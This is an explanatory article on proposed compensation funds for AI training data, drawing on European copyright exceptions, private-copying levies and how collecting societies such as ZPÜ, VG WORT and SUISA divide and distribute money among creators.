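# Compensation funds for AI training data and their effects on data provenance

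## Levies, collecting societies and training-data records

A compensation fund for AI training data collects money from companies that build or sell AI models and pays it to the people whose works were used to train them. The idea draws on copyright levies, which are compulsory payments, imposed by a law or tariff, that compensate for mass uses of works that nobody could license one by one. Many countries, for example, put a small charge on copiers, blank discs and phones because people use them to copy music, films and books at home. Several governments, companies and scholars want something similar for AI. No general AI levy has a track record yet, so the case for and against one rests on the effects of older levies, economic models and argument.

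### Training, and the price of one work

A language model starts out as a very large set of random numbers. Its developer assembles a training corpus, all the data the model will train on, mostly by running crawlers (programs that visit web pages and copy what they find) and by adding datasets that others have put together. Software removes duplicates and junk and cuts the text into short pieces. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Image and music models are trained on other tasks, but the general method is the same.

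Copyright law is relevant because AI training involves copying. The crawler saves a page, and the developer stores and reworks the file. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) accordingly treats training as involving acts of reproduction. Advocates general propose solutions to the judges of the EU's Court of Justice. The finished model consists of numbers and contains no list of the works used, although models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them word for word.

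A single work is very hard to price. Measuring its contribution directly would require training the model again without it, which is expensive, and the difference would probably be too small to detect. Dividing a total by the number of works is easier, but if a fund held €1 billion and the corpus contained ten billion documents, each document would earn ten cents, which is less than it costs to find out whom to pay. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a post on a copyright-law blog, likewise argues that the revenue attributable to any one work in a vast dataset is likely too small to matter much economically to its owner. A developer may well notice the absence of a large newspaper archive, however, and the archive's owner can afford lawyers.

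### Four legal arrangements

The law can deal with mass copying in four broad ways. They differ in whether a rightsholder can refuse and whether a rightsholder gets paid. (A rightsholder is whoever holds the copyright or a related right: the author, or perhaps a performer, a publisher or a producer.)

Under a free exception, certain users may copy without asking or paying. Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), for example, lets universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums copy works for computer analysis in scientific research, provided they have lawful access. Under the directive, member states are not to compensate rightsholders for this copying, on the ground that any harm would be minimal.

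An exception with an opt-out also permits copying without payment, but only until the rightsholder objects. Article 4 of the same directive works this way. It governs most commercial training in Europe, so it is discussed in more detail below.

Under individual licensing, developers and rightsholders settle all terms by contract. Developers signed more than 79 such agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study cited in the Wolters Kluwer post. The post adds that only well-funded companies can take this route. In an intermediate form of licensing, rightsholders authorise a common organisation to negotiate for them. The Swedish music society STIM announced such a licence for AI in September 2025. But this form covers only those who have joined the organisation, and small creators often lack the time or knowledge to do so.

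A statutory licence is permission, granted by law, to use works in return for payment at a regulated rate. Private copying is the standard example. In many European countries, a person may copy a song for private use even if the composer objects, and the composer receives a share of the levy on the copying device. The composer then has a remuneration right, which is a right to be paid for a use but not to forbid it.

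The right to forbid a use and the right to be paid for it can also belong to different people. Under a Belgian law of June 2022, authors and performers who have signed their exclusive rights over to a producer keep a right, which they cannot waive or transfer, to be paid directly by streaming and content-sharing services. *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) sets out Szpunar's non-binding advice that EU law does not, in principle, rule out such a split. His conditions include that the same use must not be paid for twice and that rightsholders must remain free to allow a use at no charge. He also found some of the Belgian rules contrary to the freedom to provide services.

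In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) describes the choice among legal regimes as a simple trade-off in which easier access to data means less direct benefit to its owners. A levy doesn't fit this description well, because it can give developers access to every work and still pay for the use. Under a levy, owners lose the power to refuse, which may matter far more than the money to people who object to AI training on principle.

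A statutory licence might also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only in certain special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that a licence narrow enough to pass this test would give developers little legal certainty, while one broad enough to be useful would probably fail. This objection is serious but not decisive, because the post concedes that private copying affects enormous numbers of works and still passes the test, and that adequate payment can greatly reduce the harm to owners. Whether a licence passed would depend largely on how it was drafted.

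### Article 4 and the opt-out

Article 4 concerns text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Anyone, including a company, may copy works for this purpose and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, provided that they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not reserved the right. Lawful access includes access to works openly available online. Once a rightsholder has made a reservation of rights, commonly called an opt-out, a developer needs permission to mine the work.

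For works publicly available online, the European Union directive requires reservations to be machine-readable, for example in metadata or a website's terms and conditions. For other works, a contract or a simple declaration can be enough. The most common tool is robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages of a website. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) records that the companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to using crawlers that respect robots.txt. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not it signed the code, must have a policy for identifying and obeying reservations.

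The opt-out mechanism has well-known weaknesses. A robots.txt file applies to a web address, so it does not cover copies of a photograph that someone reposts on another site. There are also rival formats. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* names four besides robots.txt, and the Commission has been consulting on a list that everyone would have to honour. The Commission has also been finishing a study of a central registry that would recognise works by digital fingerprint, wherever they appear. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid reservation. Even when the opt-out works perfectly, Article 4 itself gives an owner only two options, exclusion or unpaid use, and any payment has to come from a separate deal.

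Whether Article 4 covered generative AI was debatable until recently. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises Advocate General Szpunar's view, delivered on 3 November 2026, that the exception generally permits training on protected works. However, he considered the point hypothetical in the case before him and warned that his views on such points were sometimes provisional. The Court has not yet given its judgment.

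The United States has no equivalent of Article 4. Whether a developer there needs permission depends on fair use, a defence that judges assess case by case. Its application to generative AI remains unsettled.

### The path of levy money

A collecting society, officially called a collective management organisation, usually handles the money from a levy. It collects money for many rightsholders and distributes it among them. The money passes through five steps, shown here with invented figures for a levy on phones.

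1. Charge. The law or tariff fixes a base (the quantity that the levy is charged on) and a rate (the amount or percentage). A charge of €5 on each of two million phones raises €10 million.
2. Collection. The society invoices manufacturers and importers and keeps back its costs. If these come to 8 per cent, €9.2 million remains.
3. Division among groups. Many schemes begin with a cultural deduction, a part set aside for grants, festivals, pensions or welfare. At 10 per cent, that leaves €8.28 million. A distribution key, the rule that divides collected money, then gives so much to authors, so much to performers and so much to producers. If authors get half, their share is €4.14 million.
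4. Payment to individuals. The society estimates whose works people used and how much. The best evidence is a report of use, a record that the user of the works supplies. An author with one hundred-thousandth of the estimated use receives €41.40.
5. What is left over. Some money belongs to works whose owners the society has not identified, found or paid. If this unclaimed money is 5 per cent of the authors' share, €207,000 sits in an account until some rule releases it, perhaps to the other authors or to a cultural fund.

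For AI, the first step is already in dispute. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, argues for charging when a finished AI product comes to market, because a payment due before training would burden development. The fourth step may matter more for the quality of records. People don't report the albums they copy at home, so private-copying schemes rely on substitutes such as sales figures and surveys. AI developers, by contrast, copy with software that can log what it copies.

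### What a provenance record contains

Data provenance is the documented origin of data: its source, owner, licence, processing and use in particular models. A full record for one item in a training corpus would hold:

- the address or supplier it came from, and the date of copying;
- the creator and the present rightsholder;
- the licence or legal exception that the developer relied on, and any opt-out in force at the time;
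- a checksum, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it;
- every processing step, with its inputs and outputs and the person or program responsible;
- the datasets that include the item, and the models whose training or testing used those datasets.

Much of this record-keeping is technically routine. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool for scientific datasets that records checksums, processing steps and responsible parties in a standard format and links each dataset to the models that used it. Rightsholders are harder to identify. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) observes that developers who scrape the web frequently keep addresses and timestamps, but that in many cases nothing in the data connects a work to its original owner. Licence labels are also unreliable. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the Data Provenance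 Initiative, an auditing project, which found that many datasets lack explicit licence documentation and that a permissive label can contradict the terms of the underlying sources. For music, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) could describe the data behind 43 of the 105 entries in its survey only as undisclosed, in-house or web-collected.

Such records are meant to answer two separate questions, which people often confuse: who owns a work, and whether a given model was trained on it. The case in which Szpunar gave his November opinion shows the difference. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the company relied on the separate right that EU law gives press publishers and claimed no copyright in the articles, so even one short news item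 may have more than one rightsholder. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Gemini had been trained on the articles. He did presume that the chatbot had used them to answer questions, since it can fetch web pages when a user asks. A chatbot's close paraphrase of an article is therefore weak evidence that it was trained on that article.

An ownership registry cannot show whether a work was used to train a model, and the summaries that EU law now requires from developers show this only in part. The summaries must list the top 10 per cent of web domains scraped (fewer for small firms), but a listed domain does not show whether a particular article remained after filtering. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) surveys technical methods for checking that certain records were in the training data even when the developer cannot share it.

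Paying individuals from a levy requires knowing who owns each work, but it doesn't require records of which works were used in training if the money is divided according to sales or some other measure of popularity.

### What a levy could change

Alignment means getting a model to act as intended and in line with human values. A model gets much of its knowledge, language ability and understanding of how people think and behave from its training corpus. When the corpus contains little from a group or language, the model has less information for serving those people or weighing their values.

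A compensation fund that pays by recorded use gives developers and creators a reason to keep records, whereas a flat charge on revenue may give them none. Some owners who now opt out to avoid unpaid use might leave their works in if they were paid, though a statutory licence might give them no choice. The diversity of training data depends partly on those decisions and partly on who benefits from the fund's distribution rules. Biga argues that countries with restrictive rules give up the chance to develop models that understand their own cultures and languages. A levy could keep material from those cultures and languages available for training, but ten cents a document is too little to fund new writing.

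## How levies on devices and copying are charged and divided between groups

Levies on private copying are the closest working model for an AI fund. They date from the 1960s, when tape recorders let people copy music at home and lawmakers began to charge the companies that sold the machines. Phones have since replaced tape, but the method has barely changed. Under the EU's 2001 copyright directive, member states may permit private copying only if rightsholders receive "fair compensation", and the amount must relate to the harm the copying causes them.

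### Who pays, and for which devices

The manufacturer or importer normally owes the levy. According to *Storage Media Levy*, a guide by the law firm DORDA, the first company to sell storage media or copying equipment commercially in Austria must report the type and quantity. These reports don't identify which works anyone copied.

In Germany a joint body called ZPÜ collects the levy on most devices. ZPÜ's annual transparency report, *Transparenzbericht 2025*, puts receipts for 2025 at €199.1 million. Phones brought in €77.0 million, PCs and disc burners €57.4 million, tablets €42.2 million and smartwatches €4.4 million. More than half of the total was an estimate, because manufacturers had not yet reported their sales for the second half of the year.

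Photocopying has its own levies, called reprographic levies. VG WORT, the German society for writers and their publishers, and VG Bild-Kunst, which represents visual artists, claim them directly from the makers of copiers, printers and scanners. VG WORT's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, lists €60.5 million for the copying of text on all types of device. Photocopiers and multifunction machines accounted for €40.4 million of this, and fax machines for about €10,000. Institutions and shops that run copiers for other people also pay an operator levy. Excluding schools, this levy brought VG WORT €3.6 million, just over half of it from universities and libraries. An AI developer is more like a copy shop than a copier maker because it does the copying itself.

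Much of the litigation concerns which devices and copies the levies cover. Businesses also buy phones and hard disks, mostly for purposes other than copying films. German courts presume that buyers will use such a device for private copying unless the seller proves otherwise. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this presumption on 15 January 2026, in a case listed as *bluechip* in Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026). According to ZPÜ's summary of the judgment, the presumption is allowed only if collecting the money another way is impractical and importers can prove an exemption without excessive difficulty. At the end of 2025, ZPÜ was holding €13.6 million to refund manufacturers and importers for the difference between consumer and business rates.

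Another difficulty is whether a levy should cover copies that rightsholders have already licensed. HP and Dell objected to paying the Dutch levy for offline copies that subscribers save inside a streaming app. Golunova (2026), in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*, reports that the Court excluded such copies from the exception in April 2026. The streaming company holds the source and encrypts the copy, so the subscriber never controls it, and rightsholders can already earn licence fees that depend partly on the number of plays. The range of copies that a levy covers can therefore shrink as licensing spreads. An AI levy would raise the same question whenever a developer had already licensed an archive.

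The Court has accepted that a copy in the cloud can be a private copy, but states need not charge the cloud company for it. The Netherlands instead adds a surcharge to phones, tablets and PCs, according to the *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. In Austria, the society austro mechana has published a tariff for cloud providers well above its rates for hard drives. DORDA doubts that the tariff is justified, since neither a court ruling nor an agreement with the industry supports it.

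### Setting the rate and settling disputes

In Germany, ZPÜ negotiates rates with the trade associations of manufacturers and importers, signs framework contracts with them, and publishes tariffs based on those contracts. A company outside these associations can dispute the rate before a specialist arbitration board, then the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and finally the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The courts treat the negotiated rate as evidence of what is reasonable, even for companies that never signed. According to ZPÜ, no manufacturer or importer has yet rebutted that evidence, and the arbitration board, which at first ruled differently, now awards the tariff rates. ZPÜ still spent €1.9 million on lawyers and courts in 2025, nearly a quarter of its total expenses.

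In France, a standing commission chaired by a representative of the state sets the levy. Rightsholders' organisations hold half of the other seats, manufacturers and importers a quarter, and consumers a quarter. In any EU country, a company that thinks its national levy breaches EU law may be able to rely on EU law directly against the body that collects the levy. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Reprobel v Copaco* (2024) for collecting bodies with special powers, such as the power to demand information.

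Finland avoids arguments with manufacturers by paying the compensation out of the state budget. But in 2024 the government halved the annual amount to €5.5 million, according to CISAC. A device levy is slower and more expensive to enforce, but harder for a government to cut in a budget.

### World totals

Private copying levies brought in €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026). Europe accounts for the vast majority. ZPÜ recorded €182.1 million that year, about a sixth of the world total. The regional table in CISAC's summary, which appears to count countries with a levy system, lists 31 in Europe, 13 in Africa, four in the Americas, three in Asia and none in Oceania. Africa had only four in 2017. Not every country with a levy law collects money. Eight West African states agreed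 in 2023 to harmonise their levies, but only a few have a working system so far.

The study comes from organisations with a stake in its findings. CISAC produced it with BIEM, which represents societies that license music recordings, IFRRO, the international body for reprographic rights, and the foundation that collects the Dutch levy. BIEM's president called it ["a tool to defend creators' revenues"]. The revenue totals are probably sound, since collecting societies know what they have collected, but the estimates of untapped potential call for more caution. For example, CISAC suggests that levies on phones, computers and tablets could raise €40.3 million a year in Poland, but its own figures for the three devices add up to only €33.3 million.

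Levy receipts have been stable since 2017 in current euros, but inflation has reduced their value, and in real terms they are close to their level in 2007–2010. Their importance varies greatly between professions. Device levies brought GEMA, the German society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, €50.6 million in 2025, under 4 per cent of its income, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. At VG WORT they made up about half. Writers have far fewer other sources of collective licensing income than musicians, who can also license concerts, broadcasts and streaming collectively.

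Britain has no levy. In 2014 the government introduced a private-copying exception without a levy, but the High Court quashed it. Collecting societies now want a Smart Fund, into which manufacturers or importers would pay once for each device, typically 1 to 3 per cent of its sale value. EconoTimes' *UK Collecting Society Leaders Urge Device Fund as Government Seeks More Evidence* (2026) reports that supporters expect £250 million to £300 million a year. That is much more than ZPÜ collects in Germany, which has a larger population. Basing the charge on sale value may explain part of the difference. On an £800 phone, 1 to 3 per cent is £8 to £24, whereas the benchmark phone levies that CISAC calculated for five countries range from €1.15 to €4.28. The British government says that streaming may have reduced private copying and that it needs more evidence of what people do now. The fund's published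 materials present it as payment for copying and storage on devices, and not for AI training.

### Nine German societies

ZPÜ uses surveys of what people copy and on which devices to divide its receipts among nine collecting societies. Each society then divides its share under its own rules. ZPÜ commissioned 13 of these surveys between 2008 and 2018. The 2018 survey covered 19 products and had more than 16,000 participants.

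ZPÜ turns the answers into money in three steps. It first estimates how many copies of each type of work (songs, films, audiobooks and so on) people make with a device over its working life. It then multiplies that number by the average length of such a work and by a value per minute:

score of a type of work = number of copies × average minutes × value per minute

Each type receives a share in proportion to its score. Texts and pictures have no playing time, so ZPÜ in effect counts each as one minute long. Finally, ZPÜ divides each type's share among the groups that helped make the works. Authors usually get half, performers a quarter and producers or event organisers a quarter.

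As an invented example, suppose people use a phone to copy 1,000 songs of 3.5 minutes and 20 films of 120 minutes, and a minute of film counts for twice as much as a minute of music. Music then has 3,500 weighted minutes and film has 4,800, so music gets 42 per cent of the money from phones. If the minutes counted equally, music would get 59 per cent. The number of copies comes from the surveys, but the value per minute is largely a matter of judgement. ZPÜ bases it mainly on economic factors, such as production costs or the loss from copying, and also considers cultural value and how many people contribute to a work.

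The published percentages for periods from 2018 onwards differ widely by device. In this table the last row combines five societies.

| Society | Whom it represents | Phones | PCs | TV recorders | Audio devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA | Composers, lyricists, music publishers | 32.5% | 21.5% | 13.1% | 46.4% |
| GVL | Performers, record producers, event organisers | 36.4% | 27.2% | 22.1% | 48.8% |
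| VG WORT | Writers and their publishers | 14.5% | 19.9% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| VG Bild-Kunst | Visual artists, photographers, some film authors | 7.5% | 12.4% | 11.2% | – |
| GWFF, VFF, VGF, GÜFA, TWF | Mainly film and television producers | 9.0% | 18.9% | 40.4% | – |

(Rounding leaves two of the columns at 99.9 per cent.)

A change in what people buy therefore moves money between professions even if the formula stays the same. The survey's age also matters, because streaming has changed how people use their phones since 2018, yet ZPÜ's accounts show no spending on empirical studies in 2025.

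### Surveys in Switzerland, fixed shares in France

Switzerland has charged producers and importers of blank media since 1992. SUISA, the Swiss music society, collects the money for itself and four other societies: ProLitteris, SSA, Suissimage and Swissperform. Link's *How private copying produces revenue* explains that representative surveys determine how much of the copied material each society represents. The surveys establish only whether people copied music, films, videos, visual art or texts, not which individual works they copied. Link argues that finding out would intrude on people's privacy and be exorbitantly expensive. SUISA therefore relies on records from other uses, such as radio broadcasts, when it pays individual musicians.

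In France, the law fixes each group's share. For copies of sound recordings, authors get half, performers a quarter and producers a quarter. For films and other video, each of the three gets a third. Authors and publishers split the money for texts and pictures equally. Surveys of copying habits still affect how much goes to music and how much to film, but no collecting society can use new data to argue for a larger share within a category.

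Switzerland and France have settled different questions by law. Swiss surveys track changes in what people copy, but they require regular research and lead to some arguments about method. The French shares are predictable and cheap to apply, but the half given to authors is a political settlement and does not measure anyone's contribution. In Germany, ZPÜ combines the two approaches by surveying the copying and then applying a customary half-and-half split between authors and everyone else. Even complete logs from AI developers could not determine how much of a song's payment should go to the singer.

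### The fight over publishers' shares

The most expensive dispute was over the publishers' share. The 2001 directive gives performers and record producers their own rights but gives book publishers none, so publishers depend on whatever rights authors sign over to them.

Belgian law gave publishers half of the reprographic levy. In 2004 Reprobel, the Belgian collecting society, told Hewlett-Packard that it owed €49.20 for each multifunction printer it sold, and the dispute went to court. The EU Court of Justice ruled on it in November 2015, in *Hewlett-Packard Belgium v Reprobel*. It reasoned that compensation is due to the holders of the reproduction right, because copying harms them, and the EU copyright directive does not list publishers among those holders. A state therefore could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation without requiring them to let authors benefit from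 it, at least indirectly.

A German author, Martin Vogel, was already suing VG WORT over a similar practice. For decades the society had paid publishers a flat share, which was half in academic publishing. In April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in *Vogel v VG Wort*. It held that a collecting society may pay only those who own the claims from which the money comes, and that a publisher owns such a claim only if the author has validly assigned it. VG WORT then had to ask publishers to return what they had received since 2012, which press reports at the time put at roughly €100 million. Some authors let their publishers keep the money, but many small publishers were asked to repay income they had spent years earlier.

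Legislators then restored much of the old arrangement. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows member states to give publishers a share where authors have transferred or licensed rights to them. Germany did so in 2021, and its law gives authors at least two-thirds unless the collecting society decides otherwise. In 2025, VG WORT paid €17.5 million to authors and €9.4 million to publishers for academic books, which is close to that ratio. For academic articles, it paid €6.5 million to authors and €5.8 million to publishers, a nearly even split.

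The dispute matters for AI funds because publishers hold many of the largest archives and will expect a share. If a fund pays them before ownership of the claim is legally settled, it may have to ask for the money back several years later.

### Cultural deductions

French law sets aside 25 per cent of private-copying money for new work, live performance, arts education and the training of performers. More than 20 countries have similar laws, according to CISAC. In a 2013 case between Amazon and Austro-Mechana, the Court of Justice accepted a larger deduction, ruling that Austria could channel half of the levy through social and cultural institutions if these actually benefited the people entitled to compensation and did not discriminate among them.

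The limits on such deductions are again in dispute. VG WORT used to pay editors of collected volumes and subsidise the printing of academic books through a science fund. An academic author sued in 2019, arguing that this money belonged to authors. German judges referred questions about cultural funding to the Court of Justice. In February 2026 Advocate General Szpunar advised that such funding may benefit even people who hold no copyright, as long as rightsholders still receive fair compensation. The Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA, 2026) welcomed the opinion for recognising what collecting societies do for culture. A contributor to IPKat, an intellectual-property blog, saw no legal basis for it.

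The Court later ruled in favour of the authors, as Unternehmen-Heute's *Tantiemen zur Zweitnutzung von Texten* reports. The case has gone back to Germany, and Schebitz (2026), in *VG Wort*, says the next hearing is on 8 April 2027. Meanwhile, VG WORT has suspended payments to editors and is awarding no new printing subsidies. Anyone planning to spend part of a European AI levy on new writing, or on material in small languages, should wait for the outcome before setting a percentage.

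### What remains of a levy euro

The German accounts can be used to estimate roughly how much authors and publishers receive from each euro that a phone maker pays and that goes to VG WORT. ZPÜ's costs were 4.1 per cent of its receipts in 2025, which leaves 95.9 cents. VG WORT then spent 9.0 per cent of its domestic income on administration and gave 2.1 per cent to a pension fund for authors and 0.5 per cent to a fund for authors and publishers in need, which leaves about 85 cents. With a two-thirds to one-third split, authors receive about 56 cents and publishers about 28.

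The true figure may be slightly higher. ZPÜ recharged €8.2 million of collection costs to its member societies in 2025, almost exactly what it spent, so VG WORT's 9.0 per cent may already include some of these costs. If it includes VG WORT's full share of them, 88 cents of the euro remain and authors get 59. VG WORT's percentages are also averages over all its domestic income, including library lending and school copying, and the device levy could cost more or less than the average to administer.

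Either way, the publishers' share reduces authors' income by more than administration and the two welfare funds combined. In France, the cultural deduction leaves 75 cents of each euro before costs, and authors and publishers of texts split the rest equally.

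## How collecting societies calculate each creator's payment

Once ZPÜ has passed on the levy money, each German society pays individuals under its own distribution key. Some keys are based on every use of a work, while others are based on a sample or on figures for a different kind of use. A society can also pay everyone the same amount, or set a minimum and a maximum payment.

### One pot under four rules

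Suppose a society has €100,000 for three authors. Last year people copied a novelist's works 9,000 times, a historian's 900 times and a poet's 100 times.

| Rule | Novelist | Historian | Poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | €90,000 | €9,000 | €1,000 |
| Equal payment per author | €33,333 | €33,333 | €33,333 |
| Cap of €50,000, excess split equally | €50,000 | €29,000 | €21,000 |
| Cap of €50,000, excess split by use | €50,000 | €45,000 | €5,000 |

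A society needs only a list of authors to share money equally, but it needs evidence of use to apply the other rules. Both caps reduce the novelist's payment by €40,000, but the poet gets more than four times as much under the cap that splits this money equally between the two authors below it. A society can also pay the same amount for each work instead of each author. If the poet has registered 80 poems and the other two authors have registered ten books each, the poet gets €80,000.

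### Counting every use

A society can count every use that a computer logs. In Switzerland, SUISA (2026) pays for each identifiable stream or download if the rightsholder's total for the accounting period exceeds one centime. A full count includes even rarely played songs, but most of the money still goes to the hits because songs that are used more earn more.

Such counts depend on what platforms report. GEMA's *Our distributions as of 01.01.2024* (2024) describes the January 2024 payout as the first based mainly on clicks for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, after an agreement with the platforms on reporting. If a platform's data do not identify the works, SUISA divides the money according to data from other platforms with similar music. The British society PRS for Music sometimes delays payment instead. Its *Distribution Holds* lists late radio royalties, including a payment for one Oxfordshire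 station's broadcasts in late 2023. The society postponed that payment from April 2024 to July 2026 because it needed more time to confirm that the payment was accurate.

A society must also decide what each use is worth. For radio, SUISA gives ordinary music six times the weight of jingles and background music. It also pays five times the usual amount for a work's first or highest-rated broadcast in each period on the public broadcaster's radio stations. Other things being equal, a song played 100 times on those stations in one period therefore earns only about 21 times as much as a song played once.

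### Samples, and why rare works go missing

The UK's Public Lending Right pays authors, illustrators, translators and narrators when public libraries lend their books. The government funds the scheme and the British Library runs it, so it is neither a levy nor a collecting society, but its published rules show clearly how sampling works.

The British Library collects loan records from a representative sample of library authorities and scales them up, region by region, to match total lending. Suppose the sample covers one million of a region's eight million loans. A book with 50 loans in the sample gets credit for 400. The British Library then sets a rate per loan by dividing the available money by the estimated loans of registered books, adjusting for the minimum and maximum payments. The UK culture department's *Annual Libraries Report 2025 to 2026* (DCMS, 2026) lists the latest rate as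 12.40 pence per loan, with £6.54 million going to 24,992 authors. At that rate, the 400 loans would earn £49.60.

DCMS's *Consultation on the Public Lending Right rate per loan* puts the total number of loans behind this calculation at about 168 million. At 12.40 pence per loan, £6.54 million pays for only about 53 million of them. The rest presumably include loans of unregistered books and loans that take an author above the maximum payment.

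The sample also changes, with no library authority taking part for more than four years, according to the government's guidance page *Public lending right* (2013). This rotation stops one area from shaping payments permanently, but it can make income erratic for a local historian whose readers mostly live in one county.

When a collecting society samples uses instead of counting them all, a creator's payment can depend heavily on chance. Suppose a poet accounts for 100 of 10,000 uses and should receive €1,000, but the society examines only 100 uses at random. Each sampled use has a 99 per cent chance of not being the poet's, so the chance of missing the poet altogether, and paying nothing, is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent. The poet also has a 37 per cent chance of appearing exactly once and getting the correct €1,000, and a 26 per cent chance of appearing more than once and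 getting at least €2,000.

The typical error, as a fraction of the correct payment, is

√((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

where p is the author's share of all uses and n is the number of uses in the sample. With 100 sampled uses, the error is about 3 per cent for the novelist, 32 per cent for the historian and 99 per cent for the poet. Cutting the poet's chance of getting nothing to 5 per cent would take about 300 sampled uses.

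Over many years the poet's payments would still average €1,000, so random sampling isn't statistically biased against rarely used works. But most works are used much less often than the poet's. An author with one use in 100,000 has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, and a single appearance brings ten times the correct payment. Few authors live long enough for these errors to average out. Samples are also rarely perfectly random. A society that surveys only large schools or busy venues can miss specialised works year after year.

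Larger samples make payments more accurate, and computers have made them cheaper to collect. SUISA uses recording devices called hit-boxes to sample recorded music at dances and parties. In Britain, an October 2023 rule change allows the British Library to collect complete loan data from every library authority, according to DCMS's *Government response to a consultation on the Public Lending Right*.

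A society may also have to calculate payments after its surveys stop. Australian schools pay A$13 per pupil each year to copy texts and images, and the society Copyright Agency used to survey what teachers copied. Copyright Agency's *Annual Licence Fees from Schools* (2026) explains that the surveys ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and that a replacement is still before the Copyright Tribunal. The society is distributing A$54 million for 2026, before deducting costs. It combines the old survey data with teacher questionnaires, a pilot in seven schools and several lists of titles, including recent textbooks and the 1,000 most borrowed books in a lending-right scheme. Most titles from these lists get the median weight from past surveys. A new textbook can therefore earn money without any record that a teacher copied it, while an old poem that teachers started using in 2023 may earn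 nothing.

### Borrowed figures

For private copying, SUISA's proxies are other uses that it has records of. The levy money for audio copies goes to these categories:

- 33 per cent to music on public radio;
- 28 per cent to music on private radio;
- 23 per cent to recordings such as CDs;
- 16 per cent to concerts.

A composer who receives 1 per cent of the income from public radio would get 0.33 per cent of the audio money from that category, before deductions. Phones and tablets count as 90 per cent audio and 10 per cent video.

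The percentages come from a survey by the research company Gfs Zurich, which asked people where they had encountered the last work they copied, whatever source they copied it from. As Link explains, most copying now starts online, but SUISA decided not to distribute the money according to its online records because it handles only part of the music on the internet, and Swiss law forbids charging the levy on copies that people have already paid for through a download shop or streaming service. If the survey produced no usable category, SUISA assigned the money to radio, which has the broadest repertoire. As a result, even for copied video, 34 per cent of the money is distributed according to radio play.

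This key favours composers whose music gets broadcast. A song earns nothing from the levy if no station plays it and no band performs it, even if thousands of people copy it from a website. GVL, the German society for performers and record producers, has a similar bias because it divides most of its budgets mainly by broadcast minutes, with adjustments such as a cultural multiplier (GVL, 2025).

Proxies also go out of date. Before 2021, SUISA gave 33 per cent of the audio levy money to one category of CD production. By 2019, CD sales had fallen so far that this category had only CHF 1 million of its own to distribute but received CHF 2.3 million from the levy. Its rightsholders got CHF 2.17 in levy money for every franc they earned from CDs. When SUISA changed the distribution key, it expected most members to gain a little and a smaller group to lose more heavily.

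### Flat payments, minimums and caps

Flat payments need the least evidence. STIM in Sweden splits the training income from its AI licence equally among all the licensed works. This helps composers whose works the public rarely hears, but it helps prolific composers most, and an hour-long opera earns the same as a short jingle.

SUISA uses another flat measure to divide part of the money that schools pay to copy sheet music and songbooks. It pays publishers by the number of pages of teaching material in their catalogues, so a large catalogue earns more than a smaller, more popular one. If a publisher reports only titles, SUISA assumes 16 pages for each.

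Minimum payments avoid transfers that cost more to make than they are worth. Public Lending Right pays nothing below £1, an amount that takes nine estimated loans to reach at the current rate. SUISA also sets a threshold for each statement and puts smaller amounts towards its administrative costs. A creator who appears in the records may therefore still go unpaid, and the combined loss to many small creators may be significant.

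Public Lending Right also has a cap of £6,600 per author. For 2023/24, DCMS estimated that 206 of 24,275 authors would reach it. They would receive about £1.36 million, or 21 per cent of the money, while everyone else would average about £210. The cap lets the British Library pay a higher rate for all other loans, so authors below the cap gain in proportion to their loans, as in the last row of the table above. Midlist authors therefore gain much more than authors with few loans.

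### Money that nobody claims

Even a perfect count leaves money over if the society can't find the owner. The EU's 2014 directive on collective management sets a timetable for societies in member states. For money collected in 2026, a society whose financial year ends in December must:

- pay rightsholders by the end of September 2027, unless it has an objective reason for delay, such as missing reports or unidentified owners;
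- keep the unpaid money separate in its accounts and, by the end of December 2027, give its members and partner societies a list of works whose owners it hasn't identified or located;
- publish that list by the end of December 2028 if the search has failed.

If the society has made the required search, it may treat the money as non-distributable at the end of 2029, three years after the financial year in which it was collected. The society's general assembly of members then decides how to use the money. Member states can restrict that choice, for example by requiring the society to spend it on social, cultural or educational activities. Owners who come forward later may still have a claim, subject to national time limits.

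Switzerland is outside the EU, but SUISA follows nearly the same timetable for payments and lists. It holds undistributed money for longer, until five years after the end of the year in which it set the money aside, and then adds it to later distributions. For orphan works, whose owners are unknown or impossible to find, the limit is ten years. SUISA then deducts its costs and gives 75 per cent of the remaining money to its pension fund for authors and publishers and 25 per cent to its cultural foundation. For streaming, SUISA adds unclaimed sums to its payments for other works on the same platform or a similar one.

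Australia's Copyright Agency recently changed its rule so that money held over from earlier school distributions will go to writers and artists in special annual distributions.

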